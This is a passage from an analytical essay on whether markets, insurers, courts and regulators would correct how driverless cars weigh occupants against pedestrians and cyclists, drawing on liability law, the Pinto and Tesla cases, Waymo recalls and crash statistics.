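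Later work extended the finding to pedestrians. Justin Tyndall, another economist, estimated in 2021 that about 1,100 fewer American pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2019 if the additional sport utility vehicles on the road had been ordinary cars. He also found no evidence that the move to larger vehicles had made motorists safer overall, a result the prisoner's dilemma predicts. In 2024 he reported that a front end 10 centimetres higher was associated with a 22 per cent higher risk of death for pedestrians who were hit.

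Conditions favored market feedback in this case. Vehicle size is easy to see, crashes are common enough to study, and buyers have had decades to respond, yet they kept buying larger vehicles. A weight inside a planner is invisible to buyers and matters in far fewer crashes.

The comparison is inexact because people also buy large vehicles for space and towing, and American fuel-economy rules have been more lenient towards light trucks than towards cars, so the trend does not reflect buyers' wishes alone. A setting that favours occupants offers only protection, and if buyers hardly care about it, as in Korea, makers have little reason to advertise it. The evidence from heavy vehicles therefore does not prove that makers would compete to protect their customers at pedestrians' expense, but given that evidence, it seems unlikely that customers would stop them.

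### Riders, insurers and cities

Unlike owners, people who hire a driverless taxi for twenty minutes have not bought a car that they expect to protect their family for years. They become pedestrians again as soon as they get out, and they can switch to another company the next day if the city has one.

The operator's position changes more. The operator runs the whole fleet, so it can study every crash, and it may have to pay for injuries inside and outside its cars. In the earlier example, braking gives a pedestrian a 0.18 chance of dying, while swerving gives the occupant a 0.09 chance and a cyclist a 0.03 chance. If every death costs the operator $10 million, braking has an expected cost of $1.8 million and swerving $1.2 million, so the cheaper choice is also the one that gives everyone's death equal weight.

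If a rider's death cost another $10 million in lost bookings, swerving would cost $2.1 million, and the operator would save money by braking into the pedestrian. It is uncertain which death would cost the operator more. Cruise lost its permit after its taxi injured a pedestrian, not a rider, although much of the penalty resulted from its lack of candour.

Insurers compensate people outside the car who are harmed, so the price of insurance reflects those people's interests. Contissa and colleagues expect an insurer to charge more, or cover less, if a passenger chooses an egoistic setting. But the extra charge might be too small to matter. If such a setting caused one additional death in every ten billion miles, a car that travels 10,000 miles a year would cause an average of one millionth of a death annually. At $10 million per death, that adds $10 to the yearly premium. Many owners would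 gladly pay this. An economist might accept the arrangement because the owners would be covering the cost, but someone who objects to selective sacrifice would still object that they had bought the right to shift danger onto a stranger.

Insurers also need enough claims to set such a price. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re published a comparison covering 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That is good evidence about overall safety, but two claims are too few to show whether the planner favoured riders over cyclists.

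Participants in the Korean experiment preferred cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was responsible. This suggests that customers would welcome such an arrangement, which would strengthen this pressure. A company that insures a million cars has far more reason to examine its planner than an owner has to question a $10 difference in a premium.

Cities and their residents can also respond on behalf of people who never ride. A city can favour one operator over another when it hires shuttles or allocates pick-up points, and it can ask for injury figures in return. Public anger builds faster, but it depends on what people find upsetting. Bonnefon and colleagues expected rare dilemmas to get disproportionate attention for this reason. When a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco, in October 2025, a city supervisor called for local voters to decide whether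 driverless cars could operate in their area.

Bracanović points out that many utilitarians reject killing one healthy patient to save five, because people who knew of the practice would be afraid to visit hospitals. Publicising a rule that sacrifices passengers could likewise make people go back to driving themselves, which may be more dangerous. The sixth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues gives this some support.

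An operator that wants to keep the public's trust has good reason to avoid any crash that would shock people. It has less reason to avoid a small, steady shift of risk, because a planner that made every cyclist slightly less safe might never cause an incident that anyone remembered.

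## Would courts and regulators correct them?

Pedestrians do not choose which cars other people buy, but if a car hits them, they or their families can sue its maker. Lawsuits therefore give people outside the car an influence over its design that sales do not, provided companies consider the risk of being sued when they design it.

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that companies think about little besides legal liability. He borrows from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who suggested in 1897 that people look at the law as a "bad man" would. Such a man ignores ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. Casey expects profit-making companies to act like him and reduce only the harm they must pay for. He argues that citizens who dislike the result should change what companies must pay for, because lecturing engineers won't help.

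As evidence, Casey points to Tesla's decision to tie Autopilot's speed to the legal limit. Every extra mile per hour changes the risk to passengers and strangers, but nobody expected Tesla to work out the morally right speed for each road, and its engineers relied on the law instead.

### Five teenagers and one passenger

In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, and an approaching driverless car cannot stop in time. It can hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside.

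If the company is strictly liable, it pays for any harm the car does, whoever was at fault. Hitting the teenagers would mean five payouts and overturning the car only one, so the company programs the car to swerve. But some places treat contributory negligence as a complete defence, so people whose own carelessness helped cause an accident get nothing. The company would then owe nothing for hitting the teenagers but would still owe one payout for overturning the car, so it programs the car to stay on course. Casey stresses that the two cases are morally the same.

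Only a few American states keep the complete defence. Most reduce a careless victim's damages in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, and many of them pay nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame. Suppose the teenagers were 60 per cent to blame and every injury is equally expensive. Measured in full payouts, the choices cost:

| Legal rule | Staying on course | Swerving | Cheaper choice |
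|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5 | 1 | Swerve |
| Any carelessness bars a claim | 0 | 1 | Stay on course |
| Blame reduces damages in proportion | 2 | 1 | Swerve |
| The same, but nothing for victims mostly to blame | 0 | 1 | Stay on course |

Under the proportional rule, the company prefers to hit the teenagers only if they were more than 80 per cent to blame. If they were 40 per cent to blame, a car that minimised payouts would swerve in Pennsylvania, which uses the last rule in the table, and drive into them in Maryland, which keeps the complete defence.

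The example also assumes that the passenger always gets paid. Without strict liability, the passenger would have to prove that the company was careless or the car defective, and a jury might not see sparing five people as proof of either. The company would then owe nothing whichever choice it made, so it would have no legal reason to favour the passenger or the five. The complete defence might also fail. An old exception lets careless victims recover from a defendant who had the last clear chance to avoid hurting them, and a lawyer could argue that the car had that chance.

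Casey concedes in a footnote that insurance, legal uncertainty, consumer psychology and bad publicity complicate the analysis, but thinks they would make the cars' behaviour "more nuanced", not more ethical.

### What a court would ask

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Another American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as an inequality. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution even though:

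*B < P × L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a better sensor costs $300 per car and prevents an accident in one car out of 10,000, and the average accident does $5 million of harm. The sensor saves an average of $500 per car, so leaving it out is negligent.

Casey notes that companies will use their own costs in this calculation instead of society's. If only half of injured people received compensation, the $300 sensor would save the company $250 per car in payouts, so the company would leave it out. Legal feedback is accurate only if victims can find out what happened, afford a lawyer and prove their case.

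An injured person can argue that the product has a design defect, rather than that the company was careless. Many American courts use a risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The injured person usually has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Some courts also consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

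Courts could apply the risk-utility test to the weights inside a planner. In the earlier example, a car that gives its occupant double weight brakes and hits a pedestrian. With equal weights it would swerve, which would cut expected deaths from 0.18 to 0.12. The pedestrian's lawyer could present equal weights as the alternative design, since changing a number costs almost nothing. If the car had swerved and killed the cyclist, the cyclist's family would struggle to name a better design, because braking leads to more expected deaths. A court that reasoned this way would be offsetting lives against each other, which German lawyers would find hard to accept.

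However, a jury may not reason this way. It would focus on the cyclist killed by a car that steered towards them, while the pedestrian who was spared would seem abstract. A cautious company might prefer its cars to brake in lane, even where swerving would save more people, because braking is easier to defend in court.

Who gets sued depends on who was driving. Gurney's *Sue My Car Not Me* (2013) makes the manufacturer's liability depend partly on how well the person in the driver's seat could have stepped in. *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), also by Gurney, considers whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government should choose the "crash-optimization algorithm", the method by which a car determines whom or what to hit. Gurney expects society to want cars to minimise harm regardless of fault, which is incompatible with Casey's car that runs over careless teenagers. The lawyer William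 Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have since proposed giving the "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer liable for any breach. A victim could then compare the car's behaviour with a careful driver's and would not need experts to find the fault in the software.

### Injuries that cost less

The weakest point in Casey's argument is that courts do not put the same price on everyone. Compensation for a death often includes the income that the dead person would have earned for their family. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists:

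| | Well-paid cyclist, aged 35 | Retired cyclist, aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying if hit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Payout for a death | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected payout | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

Steering towards the younger cyclist would minimise deaths. A company that wanted to minimise payouts would steer towards the older one instead, even if the older cyclist were certain to die, because that death would still cost only $1.5 million.

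A car cannot detect a person's income, but it may be able to recognise children and old people, who usually have little or no income to replace. German and European rules against weighting personal characteristics would forbid a company to give them less protection for that reason. The rules might not forbid it to set speeds according to what a death costs it in each district. For example, driving more slowly might cost a robotaxi company $3 million a year in each of two districts and prevent one death a year in each. If a death costs the company an average of $5 million in the rich district and $2 million in the poor one, it saves money by slowing down only in the rich one. Its cars would then put poorer people at greater risk without identifying any of them.

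Survival can also make an injury more expensive, because a badly injured person may need decades of care. If *p* is the chance that a victim dies, *D* the payout for a death and *S* the average payout for a survivor, the expected payout is:

*pD + (1 − p)S*

Making a crash more survivable lowers the company's costs only if it pays less for a survivor than for a death. It usually does, since most injuries heal. But if its car was about to hit someone hard enough to cause lasting disability, the company could save money if the crash were slightly worse and killed the person.

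No carmaker is known to program its cars like this, and one that did would risk ruinous damages if a lawyer found the instructions. The greater danger is that a planner trained on insurance claims could learn the pattern without anyone intending it. Legislators could apply Casey's own remedy and change what companies pay for the harm they cause. In 2019 California stopped courts from reducing awards for lost earnings on the basis of race, ethnicity or sex. If every death cost a company the same amount, it would have no financial reason to hit the retired cyclist rather than someone else.

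### The Ford Pinto

Companies also have a reason to avoid putting comparisons of lives with money in writing. In May 1972 a nearly new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at about 30 mph. Fuel leaked and the Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries.

In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which were meant to punish Ford. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that sum in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The appeal court noted that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 mph, and condemned Ford for balancing "human lives and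 limbs against corporate profits".

The appeal court relied on evidence including the crash tests and a plan to save money by postponing protection for fuel tanks, not on the Ford memo that people often connect with the verdict. The memo compared a fuel-system change costing $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, and valued each death prevented at about $200,000. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, who used a similar value for a life. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks of all makes rather than the Pinto specifically, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, sets out these facts about the memo.

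In 1973 a General Motors engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 each, divided the result by 41 million GM cars, and got about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about this calculation ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether such analyses make juries angrier. He asked several hundred people eligible for jury service to judge carmakers whose designs had led to fatal burns. Participants more readily punished companies that had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save. Companies that put a higher value on life tended to face larger awards, perhaps because participants used the company's figure as a starting point and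 went above it.

Viscusi's participants answered alone and on paper, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. The experiments also measured jurors' reactions, not what companies learn from them. A company could respond by building a safer car or by no longer writing down its comparisons of designs. The second response would hinder the first, because engineers who never compare designs will miss inexpensive improvements.

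Driverless cars sharpen this conflict. If a car's planning software uses explicit weights, its trade-offs are written in the code, and a lawyer could show a jury a line that counts a pedestrian as half an occupant. A neural network trained end to end may have no such line. If juries punish visible trade-offs, companies have a reason to prefer software whose trade-offs nobody can read, which would be harder to inspect and probably more dangerous for pedestrians.

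Companies that stay silent also take risks. In the Pinto case, Ford had a cheap fix and evidence that the car needed it, so a company could lose on the same facts even without a written analysis. Much of Cruise's punishment was for its lack of candour, and missing evidence hurt Tesla in the most important trial so far.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

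The two sides agreed on many of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound a warning. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode a 45 mph limit, and the parties disagreed about whether this also switched off automatic emergency braking. Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on county roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and starting again.

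After the 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a white truck, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply. The board cannot order a recall or impose a fine, so Casey's "bad man", who cares only about penalties, would also have ignored the recommendation.

In August 2025 a jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued mainly that Tesla had failed to limit Autopilot to suitable roads or make sure drivers paid attention, and Marquette University Law School takes the verdict as a sign that the jury agreed. There were also suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. Tesla said its failure to produce evidence earlier was a mistake but not deliberate, according to Fortune (2025).

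The jury set a higher figure for the survivor's injuries than for the death. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33 per cent of the total, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

A company can save money by keeping a human nominally in charge, as McGee's share of the blame shows. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid a third of the cost of a crash that its design helped to cause. A company that runs driverless taxis has no driver to share the cost with.

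In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). If the limit applied to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The appeal appeared to be undecided in early December.

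The verdict required Tesla to pay damages, but not to change the car. The main change had come earlier, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and stricter lockouts. An expert for the victims thought the updated version would "probably" have prevented the crash, because it would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. But Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

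Few such cases reach a jury. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, and kept the terms confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A secret settlement costs the company money, so it may encourage safer design, but other manufacturers and the public learn little from it. Customers with smaller losses need to sue together, but in October an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian owners bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports.

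### Waymo's recalls

Recalls have changed Waymo's cars much faster. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA what was wrong and how they fixed it, so the filings are also a rare record of how a driverless car prioritizes competing goals.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to let it through. In effect, the software put the bus's progress above its passengers' safety, although no engineer seems to have intended this.

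The first case Waymo knew of in which one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo had installed a fix in every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case, and decided on a formal recall two weeks later. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

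The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Government Technology reports that the local school district complained of another case, in which a pupil was still in the road, and said that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

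A fault in how Waymo's software ranked hazards also led to a recall in the summer of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 18 May, seven of them passed between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo raised the priority of construction zones and made its cars slow down whenever they might be in one. It had to recall them again in November because they could still enter closed freeway lanes.

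| Fault | What Waymo changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | Staying stopped now outranks letting the bus through | 8 weeks from the first known event |
| Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | Cars avoid such roads when flooding is likely | The same day; the final software fix took longer |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Better recognition, higher priority and lower speeds | 11 weeks from the first event in the filing |
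| Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now | Waymo was still working on a fix in late November |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its fleet that day but was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it can change them without asking anyone to visit a garage or accept an update.

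It is hard to tell how much of this the regulators caused. Waymo often corrected the software or restricted its cars before deciding on a recall, so the recall mostly recorded a change it had already made. The prospect of an investigation may still have made Waymo act sooner. The regulator's influence is clearer in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

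The second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and then collided with something. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

None of these recalls dealt with a harm scenario. They are good evidence that regulators and companies can correct a bad ranking when it repeatedly causes illegal driving that people can film, but a slight shift of risk onto cyclists would break no traffic law.

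### What regulators can see

Regulators get much of their information from crash reports. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The original order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes, and the agency extended this to five days in 2025. The order helps investigators notice patterns across a fleet, but it does not itself change any vehicle.

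Crash reporting also leaves gaps. It doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. A report describes the crash that happened, not the paths the planner rejected, so it cannot show whether a car that hit a cyclist had given the cyclist a lower weight than its passenger.

Several investigations were open in late 2026. On 6 November NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company completed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The National Transportation Safety Board was investigating the incidents in Austin.

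Both agencies were also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Waymo has said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Investigators could ask whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school. They could answer that general safety question without deciding whom a car should hit.

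### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union is about to make such lawsuits easier. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person can therefore sue the company that wrote the driving software as well as the carmaker. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that a defect caused damage. This is narrower than the strict liability in Casey's example, where the company pays for all the harm its car does.

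The rules change most for software updates. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared only after a new software release, so in Europe a company could not defend itself against such a fault by showing that the car had originally worked properly. A large enough update may also bring an older car under the new rules, because the directive can treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied.

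A pedestrian who suspects that a car put its occupant first would also gain a way to get relevant evidence from the company. If the pedestrian presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. It makes the same presumption if the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The European ban on putting occupants' lives ahead of other people's could be such a rule, but no court has decided this yet.

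A company that uses a single trained network could hand over everything it has without revealing any weight the software gives to the pedestrian's safety. But the directive also lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the pedestrian shows that it is likely. The pedestrian's experts might show this by testing the software in a simulator.

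## Can feedback arrive fast enough, and who pays while it does?

Waymo could fix its school-bus fault within weeks because its cars passed stopped buses often enough for people to notice. A rule about whom to endanger may apply so rarely that even the company could not tell from experience whether it was a good one. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often such situations occur.

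### How often do harm scenarios occur?

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) says the circumstances of a trolley case are "vanishingly unlikely" to coincide, and that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. Their absence proves little, because a driver who swerves in half a second and hits a cyclist seldom knows what would have happened in the other lane, and police reports rarely record it. Andrew Chatham, the Google engineer who recommended braking, told reporters that it would take "a pretty extreme situation" for anything else to be correct, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016), but this was an engineer's judgement rather than a count. *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*, by Robinson, Sun and colleagues, combines crash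 records with ethical theories to model three risky scenarios, but its purpose was to guide the design of algorithms, not to measure how often the scenarios happen.

Any count of harm scenarios would also depend on how they are defined. A car that passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry shifts a little risk from one to the other, and cars do this all day. If the definition requires every option to be likely to kill somebody, a harm scenario might happen less than once in a billion miles.

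Crash records give an upper limit on how often the worst cases occur. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published rates imply about 183 crashes that injured someone, including three that caused serious injury or death. Even if the car had faced a choice of victims in all three, that would be one such choice per 90 million miles.

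The ceiling leaves out some crashes, because Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. This is fair to human drivers, since police records also leave out vehicles that nothing hit. But in Lin's junction example, the car dodges a pickup truck, which then runs into the children. Nothing touches the car, so the comparison would omit that crash, although Waymo might have to report it to NHTSA.

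### The statistics of rare events

A fleet can learn something from events that have not happened. If an event occurs at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*⁻ʳⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*e*⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A company whose cars have driven three million miles without hitting a cyclist can be 95 per cent confident that they hit fewer than one cyclist per million miles on average. This rate is called the 95 per cent upper bound.

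Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure that death rate to within 20 per cent, the same hundred cars would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone.

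Their test of 275 million miles without a death looked unreachable in 2016, when Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million more in the next three months, so they probably passed 275 million in July. Reaching that mileage did not complete the test, which allows no deaths and uses a single death rate covering every kind of American road. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

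Harm scenarios may be much rarer than deaths. Suppose a car meets one genuine dilemma per billion miles. A fleet that has driven 220 million miles then expects 0.22 of them, and most fleets of that size would have met none. To compare two rules, a company might want 30 cases under each, which would take 60 billion miles. The table shows how much depends on the assumed frequency, at Waymo's recent pace of roughly 200 million miles a year:

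| One dilemma every | Expected in 271 million miles | Miles for 30 cases under each rule | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 27 | 600 million | 3 years |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 6 billion | 30 years |
| 1 billion miles | 0.27 | 60 billion | 300 years |

Even 30 cases under each rule could miss a large difference between them. If somebody died in half the cases under one rule and a quarter under the other, the comparison would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 per cent, the company would need nearly 400 cases under each rule, or about 775 billion miles of driving.

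A bigger fleet would gather experience faster. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars did all of that driving, they would cover 60 billion miles in about a week. Experience can correct a rule for harm scenarios, but most of it would come after some rule was already in force on every road, and changing it then would be expensive, as Collingridge warned about technology in general.

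### What the safety figures show

Feedback on overall safety no longer has this problem. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police records for the humans and the crash reports that NHTSA requires for its own cars. It leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its figures to June 2026 work out roughly as follows:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
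|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance alone could cause a good deal of variation. An exact calculation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in serious crashes and about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in injuries of any kind.

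Earlier results support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, whose work underlies Waymo's method. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 per cent below the human rate. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

The best check from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of every relevant crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95 per cent confidence interval: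 60 to 75 per cent). The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure rests on only two crashes.

These studies face several criticisms, and some matter more than others:

- **Unreported human crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury figure because the police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, which is still large.
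- **Empty cars.** Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.
- **A low bar.** The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to the standard in its title, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not by itself make a car safe.
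- **Mixed software.** Waymo pools every version of its software. The totals describe an average of past cars and could hide a fault in the latest release.

None of this makes it plausible that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than the drivers they replace. But the result covers only Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their comparable rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) and measured about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

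The figures are also relevant to selective sacrifice. In the town of one million people, Program A saved lives overall but put pedestrians in more danger than before. Waymo's record suggests that its cars have not done this, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell steeply. More miles made this conclusion possible. With 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes to analyse, and their estimate ranged from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many.

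Showing that every group is safer than before does not show how the planner weighs one group against another. The rate at which airbags inflated inside Waymo's cars was 95 per cent below the rate for human drivers, while the rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle was 82 per cent below it. This gap could mean that the cars protect their own passengers at other people's expense. It could also arise because other drivers often run into the back of Waymo's cars, and a rear impact is less likely to set off airbags in the car in front. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which the Waymo car was hit from behind and two in which it hit the other car. The totals fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require the planner's own records.

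### The cost of waiting

If a safer car exists, every month of delay in releasing it leaves people exposed to human drivers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated the harm from such delays. They modelled 500 possible futures and compared releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

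RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and do 80 per cent of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of the 500 futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

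The result depends on the model's assumption that cars improve mainly because people use them, so a ban on early use also delays improvement. Kalra and Groves recognised that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but thought this implausible.

Waymo's history partly contradicts them. After 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in little more than a minute, its injury crash rate was already 80 per cent below the human rate. Waymo achieved this in a few cities, after years of supervised testing and simulation, and with remote staff to advise its cars. The figure also measures injuries rather than deaths. Still, at least one company seems to have come close to the stricter standard before its cars were common. That weakens the case for releasing a car that is only slightly safer than a human driver, though it doesn't justify holding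 back one that is already much safer.

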